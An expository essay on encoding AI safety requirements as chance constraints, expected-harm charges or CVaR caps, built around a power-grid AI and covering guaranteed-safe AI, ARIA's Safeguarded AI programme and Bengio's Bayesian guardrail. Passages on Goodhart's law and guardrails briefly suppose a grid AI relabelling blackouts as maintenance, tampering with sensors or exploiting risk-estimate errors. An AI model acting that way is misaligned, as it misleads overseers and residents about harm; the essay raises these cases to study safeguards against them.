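# Chance constraints, expected harm and conditional value-at-risk as ways to encode safety requirements

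## Three ways to turn a concern about harm into a formal requirement

A safety requirement for an automated system usually starts as a sentence, such as "this system must not hurt people", and somebody has to turn it into a formula that a computer can check. Three formulas are common. A chance constraint limits the probability that harm exceeds a stated level. An expected-harm rule either caps or penalizes the average harm over all possible outcomes. A limit on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) caps the average harm over the worst few percent of outcomes. Chance constraints come from operations research, expected harm from economics and cost–benefit analysis, and CVaR from finance, where it measures a portfolio's average loss in the worst cases. Given the same facts, each formula can lead to a different choice of system.

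### One concern, many possible calculations

Suppose an electricity company wants an AI to run a regional power grid, deciding minute by minute which plants generate power and where it flows. The residents fear blackouts.

The fear of blackouts is too vague to program as it stands. The designers first have to decide whether ten minutes without power in one street counts as a blackout, whether one household without power for ten hours is as bad as ten households without it for one hour, and whether a hospital should count for more. Grids also fail under human operators, so the designers have to decide whether the AI is responsible for every blackout or only for the additional ones it causes. Even then, they don't know whether the residents care about how often blackouts happen, how much power is lost in total, or how bad the worst blackout gets. Two residents who both want "no blackouts" can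 disagree about this without realising it.

The first step is to choose a scale for harm. Let $L$ be a random loss of zero or more, where larger is worse. In the grid example, $L$ is the number of customer-hours without power in one year, in units of 10,000. Weather, equipment faults and the AI's own decisions all vary, so each candidate system has a probability distribution over $L$. The scale already involves a value judgement, since it counts an hour without power at a hospital the same as an hour for any other customer, but this judgement is common to all three formulas. An *encoding* is the formula that expresses the residents' concern as a constraint or a number computed from that distribution.

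For a **chance constraint**, the residents pick a threshold $t$, the level of harm above which an outcome counts as a violation, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. They then require

$$P(L > t) \le \varepsilon.$$

With $t = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the loss may exceed 50,000 customer-hours in at most one year in a hundred, on average.

**Expected harm**, $E[L]$, is the probability-weighted average: multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up.

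**Value-at-risk** (VaR) turns the chance constraint around. It fixes the probability and reports the loss: the smallest level of harm that the system exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L) = \min\{v : P(L > v) \le \alpha\}.$$

Stanford's lecture slides *Chance constrained optimization* point out that a chance constraint and a limit on value-at-risk (VaR) are the same requirement. For example, requiring that losses exceed 5 with probability at most 1% means requiring that the VaR at 1% be at most 5.

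**Conditional value-at-risk** is the average harm over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. To compute it, line up the outcomes from worst to best, keep collecting until they add up to probability $\alpha$, and average what you have:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_p(L)\,dp.$$

The slides define CVaR through a minimization, which gives the same number as averaging the worst share of losses. If that share is 100%, CVaR equals expected harm. As the share shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst possible loss. CVaR is never below VaR at the same share, because VaR is the smallest loss in the group that CVaR averages.

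### Three systems and three different choices

The company has three candidate systems. Each of them either loses a fixed amount in a given year or loses nothing.

| System | Loss, if it happens | Probability of the loss | Probability of a loss above 5 | Expected harm | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 50% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 2% | 2% | 0.2 | 4 |

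In grid terms, A cuts power to about 10,000 homes for two hours every other year. B cuts power to 100,000 homes for ten hours about once every 200 years, and C cuts power to 20,000 homes for five hours about once every 50 years.

The last column is the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes. For B, these are the 0.5% in which it loses 100 and another 4.5% in which it loses nothing, so the average is $0.005 \times 100 / 0.05 = 10$. For C, the same calculation gives $0.02 \times 10 / 0.05 = 4$. A loses 2 half the time, so it loses 2 in all of its worst 5% of outcomes and the average is 2.

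Many introductions describe CVaR as the average of all losses at or beyond the VaR. The Stanford slides give this definition for continuous distributions, where it is correct, but it fails for B, whose distribution is not continuous. B's VaR at 5% is zero and all its outcomes are at or beyond zero, so this definition gives B's ordinary average of 0.5 instead of the correct CVaR of 10.

The three measures rank the systems differently. From safest to most dangerous, the order is A, B, C by the probability of a loss above 5; C, B, A by expected harm; and A, C, B by the average of the worst 5% of outcomes.

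Now suppose that B is the most profitable system, and that the company deploys the most profitable one that meets the residents' requirement. The company then deploys a different system under each of the three requirements, even though the residents' fear and the facts about the systems stay the same. A chance constraint with a 1% tolerance allows A and B, so the company deploys B. A cap of 0.3 on expected harm allows only C, and a cap of 3 on the average of the worst 5% allows only A.

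These caps were chosen to show the disagreement. With a tolerance of 1%, a cap of 0.5 on expected harm and a cap of 10 on the worst-5% average, all three rules would lead to B. But some disagreement remains whatever the caps. A has the highest expected harm of the three, so any cap on expected harm that allows A also allows B, and the company then takes B. A cap on expected harm therefore cannot lead to A. Likewise, the chance constraint on losses above 5 cannot lead to C at any tolerance.

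This example doesn't show how often the three measures disagree about real systems. If one design were less likely than its rivals to exceed any given level of harm, none of the measures would rank it behind them. The measures can disagree when the designs carry different kinds of risk, as they do here, where A's harms are frequent and mild and B's are very rare and severe.

### Constraints, penalties and utilities

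The residents also have to decide what to do with the number once they have it. A *constraint* excludes every option that fails it. A *penalty* subtracts a price for harm from the benefit and lets the total decide. Writing $b(x)$ for the benefit of design $x$, and $\rho(L_x)$ for whichever measure of its harm the residents use, the constraint version is

$$\text{maximize } b(x) \text{ subject to } \rho(L_x) \le c,$$

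and the penalty version is

$$\text{maximize } b(x) - \lambda\,\rho(L_x),$$

where $c$ is the cap and $\lambda$ the price of one unit of measured harm.

Say B earns 2 more than C each year, and the company pays $\lambda$ per unit of expected harm. B's expected harm is 0.3 higher than C's, so the company switches to C once $0.3\lambda$ exceeds 2, at a price of about 6.7. If B's profit advantage then doubles, the company switches back, and the residents would need a price of about 13.3 to stop it. A cap of 0.3 excludes B however profitable it is. This is a strength in some cases, but the cap would exclude B even if the extra profit could pay for a hospital, and it gives the company no reason to reduce expected harm below 0.3.

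A *utility*, in the sense of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is a score for each outcome such that a person who meets some consistency conditions always prefers the gamble with the higher average score. A penalty on expected harm uses the average of such a score, benefit minus $\lambda$ times harm. The probability of a violation is also an average, of a score that equals 1 when harm exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. CVaR is not the average of any fixed score, because whether a loss of 2 belongs to the worst 5% depends on what else the system might do. A loss of 2 is in the worst 5% for A, but it would not be for a system that lost 10 in one year out of ten.

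A requirement can also set a hard minimum on expected utility. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) give each stakeholder a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and a personal threshold. A stakeholder accepts a proposal if its expected utility reaches that threshold. They argue that this matches high-stakes AI deployment, where one failed check is often enough to block a release. No one has to compare utilities between stakeholders, because each stakeholder only accepts or rejects.

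Choo and colleagues suggest that a bar often represents what the stakeholder would have otherwise, such as the system now in production. The residents might not like this reading, because if their bar is "no worse than today's grid", letting the grid decay lowers it. A bar that expresses a moral minimum would stay the same even if the grid decayed.

### Why the choice matters in guaranteed-safe AI

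In ordinary politics a vague requirement can survive for years, because officials interpret it case by case. Software takes the formula literally. The clearest example is the programme of research that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out. They want AI systems to come with quantitative safety guarantees, and they build those guarantees from three parts:

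- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces checkable evidence that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model.

For the grid, the world model would cover factors such as demand, weather and line failures, and would turn a proposed controller into a distribution over $L$. The specification would contain the encoded safety requirement, and the verifier would try to prove that the controller satisfies it. An accurate world model and a valid proof can't make up for a badly chosen specification. For example, under a chance constraint with a 1% tolerance, a perfect world model and a flawless proof would certify system B, which can leave 100,000 homes without power for ten hours. That is the right result if the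 residents wanted such outages to be rare, but if they wanted to rule out anything like them, the guarantee is useless to them even though it is sound.

These guarantees are usually stated in terms of probability. Dalrymple and colleagues list three kinds: a proof that the system always meets the specification, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, and, where neither is available, an estimated upper bound on the probability of harm that converges with more computation. Their framework doesn't require a chance constraint, though. In their example of a self-driving car, the specification is a "rulebook" that can combine cost functions, logical rules about behaviour over time and probability bounds, with some taking priority over others.

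They do rule out specifications that contain an unbounded evaluation of the state of the world, which bears on the choice between caps and penalties. They want a system to be able to satisfy its specification completely and then stop optimizing. A cap of any of the three kinds fits this well, because a system already under the cap gains nothing by reducing the measured harm further. An open-ended score of benefit minus a penalty for harm fits less well, because the system may always be able to raise the score a little more.

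Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have the formula chosen by collective deliberation, because they define the specification as encoding society's criteria for risk. (One existing format is the societal risk curve, which sets how often accidents of each size may happen.) The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of speculative research, took this up in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would keep AI agents within agreed limits, and named balancing electricity grids as one possible demonstration. Its example of a specification was an upper bound on the probability of significantly unsafe consequences. In May 2026, Ammann's rewritten thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, refined this to an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to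 what would have happened had the system done nothing. That settles one of the residents' questions, since blackouts that would have happened anyway no longer count against the AI. Both examples are chance constraints, so there is already a default formula in use.

In October 2024 ARIA invited economists, lawyers and political scientists to study how diverse groups could deliberate about acceptable risk thresholds. In the call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA also asked which "quantitative bargaining solutions" could handle irreconcilable differences in people's goals and risk tolerances. It offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams, for up to 18 months from March 2025. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* team page lists the six winners, including a project on aggregating safety preferences led by the social choice theorist Markus Brill.

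In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should consent to when each voter approves of some and rejects others. In one example, the operator of an autonomous energy grid decides which actions the system may take without human approval. Their simplest rule accepts every option that at least a fixed share of voters approve. They also study rules that let a cohesive minority veto the options it likes least, in proportion to its size.

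Approval rules like these combine voters' verdicts, which already depend on how each voter's concern was encoded. Suppose three residents each use one of the three requirements above. The resident with the chance constraint approves A and B, the one with the cap on expected harm approves only C, and the one with the cap on the worst 5% approves only A. Only A passes under a majority rule, and nothing passes under a unanimity rule. If all three had expressed their fear as the same chance constraint, A and B would both have passed unanimously. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) includes the choice of training objectives and metrics among the decisions that should be open to collective input, because it can build in trade-offs between goals such as safety and cost. The choice of encoding seems to belong among those decisions too.

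At the end of 2026 the programme is still running, but its focus has changed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so ARIA had dropped plans to fund a dedicated machine-learning team. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for the team to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann has become programme director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page reports eight new cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million. It still lists energy grid balancing as a possible domain, although ARIA cancelled a planned second call for such physical applications.

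Ammann still counts collective risk thresholds among the programme's leading concerns and still asks for bargaining solutions, including for cases where information about people's attitudes to risk is incomplete. But the 18 months of funding for this work, which began in March 2025, ran out around September 2026. ARIA had planned a second phase worth £1 million, on evaluating the effects on society, with a call expected around late 2026. In mid-November the funding page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, showed only the cybersecurity call as open and listed the sociotechnical one as archived. The programme is due to end in late 2027. There is still demand for an answer. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts "Define the harms and acceptable risks" first among ten gaps in the UK's approach.

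### Bargaining over the requirement

The company and the residents could settle a disagreement by voting or by negotiating. Economists describe a negotiation between two parties as a *bargaining problem*, which consists of a set $F$ of payoff pairs $(u_1, u_2)$ that the parties could reach by agreement and a *disagreement point* $d = (d_1, d_2)$, the payoffs they get if the talks fail. On the grid, failure might mean that the old control system stays in place.

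The *Nash solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two gains over the disagreement point:

$$\max_{(u_1,u_2)\in F} (u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2), \quad \text{with } u_1 \ge d_1,\ u_2 \ge d_2.$$

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975. Let $a_i$ be the largest gain party $i$ could get from any agreement that leaves the other party no worse off than at $d$. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* is the efficient agreement (one where neither party can gain more without the other losing) at which both get the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

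$$\frac{u_1 - d_1}{a_1} = \frac{u_2 - d_2}{a_2}.$$

For example, let $d = (0, 0)$, and suppose the company and the residents can share up to 10 units of gain. The residents can use at most 4, because that is enough to prevent every blackout. The Nash solution gives the company 6 and the residents 4 (a product of 24), while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side five sevenths of its maximum, about 7.1 for the company and 2.9 for the residents.

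Neither solution changes if one side measures its gains in different units, say pounds instead of thousands of pounds. Switching to a different encoding can change them, because it can reverse the residents' ranking of A, B and C and so change which agreements count as gains for them. It also matters whether the residents propose a constraint or a penalty. A penalty keeps every system in $F$ but lowers the residents' payoff from the harmful ones, whereas a constraint removes systems from $F$ before the negotiation starts. With a cap of 0.3 on expected harm, only C is left, and the two sides can negotiate only how to divide what C earns.

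## The case for limiting the probability of harm

The requirement "this system must not hurt people" describes an event that should never happen. A chance constraint stays closer to that requirement than a limit on expected harm or conditional value-at-risk does, because it only raises the event's permitted probability from zero to a small, specified number. Its supporters see this as the smallest change that makes the requirement achievable.

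### From "never" to "almost never"

The economist A. D. Roy built a theory of investment on this idea in "Safety First and the Holding of Assets" (*Econometrica*, July 1952), a few months after Harry Markowitz published his own, much more famous theory. *Comment* (1974), a note in a finance journal, explains that Markowitz's investor maximizes expected utility, whereas Roy's investor wants to survive economically and so picks the portfolio with the lowest probability of disaster.

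Roy's investor doesn't know that probability. Romero Moreno (2010), in *La teoría moderna del portafolio*, quotes Roy's summary of the problem: the investor knows only the averages and the spread of the returns, and minimizes an upper bound on the chance of disaster. If a portfolio has mean return $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a return of $d$ or less (with $d$ below $m$) counts as a disaster, Chebyshev's inequality supplies such a bound:

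$$P(R \le d) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{(m-d)^2}.$$

If a loss of 25% would ruin the investor, a portfolio with a mean return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% has a bound on the probability of ruin of $(10/30)^2$, or about 11%. For a portfolio with a mean of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, the bound is $(20/33)^2$, or about 37%. Roy's investor therefore chooses the first portfolio, despite its lower mean return. Romero Moreno is struck by how precisely Roy anticipated value-at-risk, which finance took up only after J.P. Morgan adopted it in the late 1980s.

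Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Gifford Symonds developed chance constraints as a planning method while working out how Standard Oil of New Jersey should make, store and distribute heating oil when demand depended on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* that they first modelled the weather as an opponent in a game, which meant planning for the worst it could do. They dropped this approach because the weather doesn't foresee plans and act against them. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but demand in some possible winters would have exceeded what it could supply, and it had already run short several times. They wanted a policy that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time".

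*Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) presented the result as a general method for planning under uncertainty. Electricity companies now use it for something close to the residents' concern. A utility minimizes its expected production costs while keeping the "loss-of-load probability", the chance that its generators can't meet peak demand, below an agreed level (Küçükyavuz and Jiang, 2022, *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*).

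Safety regulators also set probability targets. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance for large aeroplanes allows each potentially catastrophic failure condition an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses one in 10,000 per reactor per year as a benchmark for damage to the reactor core. An engineer can check a design against either figure without putting a value on a crash or a meltdown.

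### Agreeing without a common scale

This is probably the most useful feature of a probability limit in a negotiation. In the grid example, system B's blackout is less likely than system C's (0.5% a year against 2%) but larger. One resident thinks B's blackout would be three times as bad as C's, and a neighbour thinks ten times as bad.

If they compare expected harm, they disagree about which system is safer. With C's blackout counting as 1, the first resident gets 0.015 for B and 0.02 for C, so B looks safer. The neighbour gets 0.05 for B and 0.02 for C. But both might accept that either blackout is a violation and that the probability of a violation should be at most 1% a year. Then B passes and C fails, and they don't have to discuss how much worse one blackout is than the other.

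The neighbour may regret this, because a probability limit ignores how far harm exceeds the threshold, and here it allows the system with the worse blackout. One remedy is to add a second limit, of perhaps 0.1%, on the probability of a blackout as large as B's. Aviation regulators similarly set looser limits for less serious failures. The residents still have to agree on which outcomes count as violations, and they may well argue about hospitals, but they only have to decide yes or no for each outcome.

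A related advantage is that the limit doesn't depend on the units of harm. If $g$ is any strictly increasing function, then

$$P(L > t) = P\big(g(L) > g(t)\big),$$

so the residents can stretch or compress the scale however they like, provided they move the threshold with it. Expected harm lacks this property. The table gives the expected harm of the three systems when the residents measure it by $L$ itself, by its square root and by its cube.

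| Scale | System A | System B | System C | Lowest expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{L}$ | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.06 | B |
| $L$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | C |
| $L^3$ | 4 | 5,000 | 20 | A |

Each system ranks safest on one of the scales. The system with the lowest average over the worst 5% also depends on the scale. It is A when the residents use $L$ and B when they use $\sqrt{L}$. The probability of a violation is 0 for A, 0.5% for B and 2% for C on every scale, with the threshold converted from 5 to about 2.2 or 125.

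How much this matters depends on whether the scale is arbitrary. Customer-hours are partly a convention, since a ten-hour blackout can be far more than ten times as bad as a one-hour blackout once food spoils and backup batteries run out. If the harm is a number of deaths, many people would say that the scale is meaningful and that a rule that ignores it leaves out the most important fact.

### Proofs and stopping points

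Probability limits also suit the tools engineers use to prove properties of systems. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing safety specifications in probabilistic computation tree logic, a formal language for statements such as "the probability of reaching a blackout within a year is at most 1%". They also grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 also requires a proof that humans can read and check.

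A limit on the probability of harm can also easily account for errors in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy that provably meets its specification for $n$ steps according to a model that is wrong with probability at most $\eta$ at each step. In reality, the policy then meets the specification with probability at least $(1-\eta)^n$. With hourly steps and an $\eta$ of one in a million, a guarantee covering a year falls from certainty to about 99.1%. To correct a guarantee about expected harm in the same way, the designers would also need to know how much harm could occur when the model is wrong, and they know least about those cases.

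This argument is about convenience, though, because specifications in this framework can include bounded reward functions. So a designer could also express a limit on average harm, as long as the measure of harm has a maximum.

A probability limit also has the stopping point that Dalrymple and colleagues want from a specification. This helps with another of their worries, Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. Suppose the grid AI is penalised for every reported customer-hour without power. It can always gain by lowering the reported number, and at some point the easiest way to do that may be to relabel blackouts as planned maintenance. If the requirement is instead a 1% limit on the probability of harm, and the AI is already at 0.8%, it gains nothing by relabelling.

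The idea of a stopping point is nearly as old as chance constraints. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, Charnes and Cooper (1963) borrowed the word "satisficing" from Herbert Simon, who used it to mean settling on an option that is good enough.

Caps on expected harm or on the average of the worst outcomes also have a stopping point, past which they require no more safety, so this argument doesn't favor probability limits over them. A stopping point also removes only the pressure that comes from the safety requirement. An AI that maximizes profit under a 1% limit on the probability of harm still has a reason to use the whole 1%, and to use it where protection is most expensive. Charnes and colleagues consider it an advantage that planners needn't list the exceptional situations beforehand, because the optimization determines them implicitly,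 but people in a remote valley that loses power in every bad winter as a result might disagree.

### A guardrail for individual actions

The limits so far apply to a whole system before anyone deploys it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose applying a limit to each action while the system is running. Their guardrail would decline any action whose probability of harm might be too high. Like Roy's investor, they don't know the true probability, so they look for an upper bound on it.

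Chance constraints treat harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and leave its definition open. The probability that an action causes harm depends on which *theory* is true. A theory here is a full probabilistic description of how the observations come about. For example, one theory of a power grid might imply that a certain transformer fails only when overloaded, and another that it also fails in extreme heat. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule raises or lowers according to how well the theory predicts the data.

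Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, although nobody knows which. Averaging the members' forecasts is dangerous if the member who is right is in the minority. Using the most alarming forecast is safe, but then a member with a far-fetched theory could block everything. Their compromise is to use the most alarming forecast from any theory that is still plausible:

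- Sort the theories from most to least probable, given the data so far.
- Keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\kappa$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it.
- For the proposed action, find the highest probability of harm under any theory that is left.
- Reject the action if this exceeds the limit $C$.

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. Under these theories, the chance that an action causes harm is 0.1%, 2% and 30% respectively, and the limit is 1%. The weighted average is 0.85%, so a guardrail that averages would allow the action. With $\kappa$ at 5%, the second theory stays in, because 8% is more than 5% of the first two theories' combined 98%, and the third drops out. The bound is then 2%, so the guardrail rejects the action. With $\kappa$ at 10%, only the first theory remains and the guardrail allows the action.

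Bengio and colleagues prove that this bound is reliable if $\kappa$ is small enough. Let $\delta$ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If $\kappa$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the bound never falls below the true probability of harm, at any time or for any action. This holds because, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's probability never drops below $\delta$ times its prior value, so the theory stays on the list.

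The guarantee can be expensive. If the true theory started at 10% and $\delta$ is 5%, $\kappa$ has to be below 0.5%. All three theories in the example then stay in, and the bound jumps to 30%. The proof also assumes that the true theory was among the candidates from the start, which is a lot to ask of any list of theories about the real world. (For data that are independent draws from one fixed distribution, they prove a version that needs no $\kappa$. It holds once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't say how much is enough.)

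The guardrails were tested in a small simulated game. An agent had up to 25 turns to choose among ten options with unknown average rewards. Any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode, so the most profitable options were also the most dangerous. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with a very small $\kappa$ rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\kappa$ close to 1, the agent often died. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that simply averages over the theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The added complexity therefore brought little benefit in this test, although simple averaging comes without the proof.

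Keeping several theories might help against tampering. "Harm happened" and "the sensors recorded harm" predict the same data while the sensors work, so no amount of that data can distinguish them. A guardrail with a small enough $\kappa$ is likely to keep both. If tampering with the sensors counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to compute the probabilities of the theories, limit overcaution, and stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate. In 2025 Bengio and a partly different group proposed a "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that would explain data and answer questions. It could also serve as a guardrail for AI agents. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded the same year, is working on it.

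### One limit or many

A limit on the probability of harm from each action can be much weaker than it sounds. Bengio and colleagues point out that a 10% chance of harm on every turn gives a 93% chance of dying over 25 turns. A grid controller that makes one decision a minute makes 525,600 decisions a year. To guarantee at most a 1% chance of a violation over the year, the limit per decision would have to be about two in a hundred million.

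The same issue comes up when there are several requirements at once. In the terminology that Küçükyavuz and Jiang use, an *individual* chance constraint limits the probability of breaking one requirement, and a *joint* chance constraint limits the probability of breaking any requirement in a group. The *union bound* connects them. If $V_i$ is the event that the system breaks requirement $i$, then

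$$P(V_1 \text{ or } V_2 \text{ or} \dots \text{or } V_n) \le P(V_1) + P(V_2) + \dots + P(V_n).$$

Suppose the region has ten districts and each has a 0.1% limit on the chance of a serious blackout. The chance of a serious blackout anywhere is then at most 1%, however the blackouts are related. If they are independent, the chance can be as high as 0.996%, so the bound is nearly exact. If one storm would knock out all ten districts together, the chance is at most 0.1%, and a company that used the bound to meet a 1% joint limit would be paying to make blackouts ten times less likely than the limit required.

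Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure comes from this kind of sum. Regulators wanted aircraft systems to cause at most one serious accident per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aeroplane has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit.

The choice between joint and individual limits also affects who bears the risk. A joint limit of 1% lets the company put the whole 1% on one district and protect the other nine perfectly. Individual limits prevent that, so residents of the remote valley should insist on a limit for their own district. They might also want a *conditional* limit, which Charnes and colleagues distinguish from a limit on total probability. A total limit of 1% a year allows a blackout to be nearly certain during an ice storm if ice storms are rare enough. A conditional limit would cap the probability of a blackout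 given that an ice storm has arrived. All of these are chance constraints, so two parties who have agreed on "at most 1%" may still disagree about which probability that limit applies to.

### Who chooses the tolerance?

Critics object that $\varepsilon$ is arbitrary and ask why a 0.9% chance of a blackout should be acceptable but a 1.1% chance unacceptable. Küçükyavuz and Jiang note that cautious decision-makers typically choose 5% or less, but this practice doesn't justify any particular number.

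Supporters can answer that the other formulas also need a number, and that a cap on expected harm or a price per customer-hour is no less arbitrary than a tolerance. They can add that a probability is easier to compare with experience. Regulators based the aviation target on accident records. There had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of these accidents, and the regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar history for bridges, where about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. They argue that when developers have to provide quantitative assessments, society can demand a clear level of safety. On this view, choosing $\varepsilon$ is a political decision, and the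 formula helps by making that decision explicit so that people can debate it.

This seems a good answer where there is a record to start from, although even the aviation regulators described their figure of a hundred failure conditions as an arbitrary assumption. The residents can compare the AI with decades of blackouts under human operators, and could begin by demanding that it do no worse. For an AI system that does something no one has done before, people would have to choose $\varepsilon$ without such a record.

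## The case for charging for expected harm

A chance constraint treats a blackout just over the threshold the same as one twenty times as large. People who favor charging for expected harm think severity should count. One argument for their view is a theorem that anyone whose choices between risky options meet four conditions ranks those options by the average of some function of the outcome.

### Four axioms and a short proof

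The theorem comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's work of 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in its entry on rivals to expected utility, lists the four conditions, or axioms. For a resident comparing power-grid systems, they amount to this:

- *Completeness*: given any two systems, she prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if she prefers A to C and C to B, she prefers A to B.
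- *Continuity*: if C ranks between A and B, some lottery between A and B is exactly as good to her as C.
- *Independence*: if she prefers A to C, she also prefers a coin toss between A and any third system to a coin toss between C and that same third system. The same goes for lotteries with other odds.

The proof is short if losses run from 0 to a known maximum, say 100. For each loss $x$, ask the resident what chance of losing 100 (and otherwise nothing) would be exactly as bad as losing $x$ for certain. Continuity guarantees that she has an answer. Call it $h(x)$, so that $h(0)=0$ and $h(100)=1$. Independence then allows her to replace every loss in a system's distribution with the lottery she finds equally bad. Only two outcomes remain, 100 and 0, and if the system loses $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, the probability of losing 100 is now

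$$\sum_i p_i\,h(x_i) = E[h(L)].$$

If two lotteries have the same two possible outcomes, she prefers the one with the smaller chance of the worse outcome. So she ranks systems by $E[h(L)]$.

For example, she might answer that losing 2 is as bad as a 2% chance of losing 100, and that losing 10 is as bad as a 10% chance. Then A is as bad to her as a 1% chance of losing 100, B as a 0.5% chance and C as a 0.2% chance, so she considers C the safest.

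The theorem supports averaging some *harm function* $h$ of the loss, but the proof does not require $h$ to be the loss itself or proportional to customer-hours. The theorem also answers the complaint that expected harm depends on an arbitrary scale, because a resident who gives the answers above has determined her scale, and the square root and the cube of the loss are wrong for her.

She might reject an axiom instead. If she regards any death as infinitely bad, she violates continuity, because no lottery with a chance of a death is as good as a long but harmless blackout. She also can't compare dangerous systems by their expected harm, since a one-in-a-billion chance of a death and a one-in-ten chance both have infinite expected harm. Few people live as if they believed that any death is infinitely bad. The independence axiom is more controversial than continuity, and ranking systems by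 the average of their worst outcomes violates it.

### The shape of the harm function

The probability of a violation is itself an expected harm, with a harm function that equals 1 above the threshold and 0 otherwise. So supporters of chance constraints also average a harm function, and the dispute is over its shape. With a threshold of 5, increasing a loss from 4.9 to 5.1 raises the harm from 0 to 1, and increasing it from 5.1 to 100 adds nothing. This step function is sensible for a dam, which either holds or breaks, but harder to defend for blackouts, which vary in size.

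A *convex* harm function is one where each extra unit of loss counts at least as much as the one before. Squared loss is the standard example. A certain loss of 1 and a 1% chance of losing 100 have the same expected loss, but their expected squared losses are 1 and 100. A strong aversion to large harms therefore fits inside an ordinary average. For the three systems, the results are:

| Harm function | System A | System B | System C | Order from safest |
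|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if $L>5$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.02 | A, B, C |
| $L$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | C, B, A |
| $L^2$ | 2 | 50 | 2 | A and C tie, then B |

If the harm function is $L^k$, B is the safest system when $k$ is below about 0.6, C when $k$ is between about 0.6 and 2, and A when $k$ is above 2. Above 2, the ranking from safest to least safe is A, C, B, the same as the ranking by the average of the worst 5%.

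We can at least ask people about the exponent, although it may look as arbitrary as the tolerance in a chance constraint. Someone who thinks losing 10 for certain is as bad as a 10% chance of losing 100 has an exponent of 1. If they think it is as bad as a 1% chance of losing 100, their exponent is 2. People may well give inconsistent answers, in which case no single exponent fits them.

### Adding up and setting a price

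Expected loss includes every outcome. If engineers halve the size of B's blackout, B's expected loss falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while its probability of a violation stays at 0.5%. A company that pays for expected loss has a reason to make that improvement and to reduce A's small outages, which never reach the threshold.

It also adds up exactly:

$$E[L_1+L_2] = E[L_1]+E[L_2],$$

whether or not the two losses are related. If each of ten districts has an expected loss of 0.02 a year, the region's is 0.2 a year and 2 over ten years, even if one storm would hit all ten districts together. For probabilities, the corresponding sum is only an upper bound.

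Convex functions are less convenient in this respect. If ten districts lose 10 each in the same storm, their squared losses sum to 1,000, but the square of the region's total loss is 10,000. The residents would have to decide whether they care about each district's loss or the region's total, and if it is the total, they can't check districts one at a time.

Finally, a charge lets people weigh harm against benefit at a stated price. Governments do this for deaths using the *value of a statistical life*, the total amount that people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one fewer expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective since March 2026, sets it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that price, 100,000 people would each pay $142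 to lower their risk of dying by one in 100,000. A $30 million crash barrier is worth building if it prevents three expected deaths, valued at $42.6 million, but not if it prevents only two.

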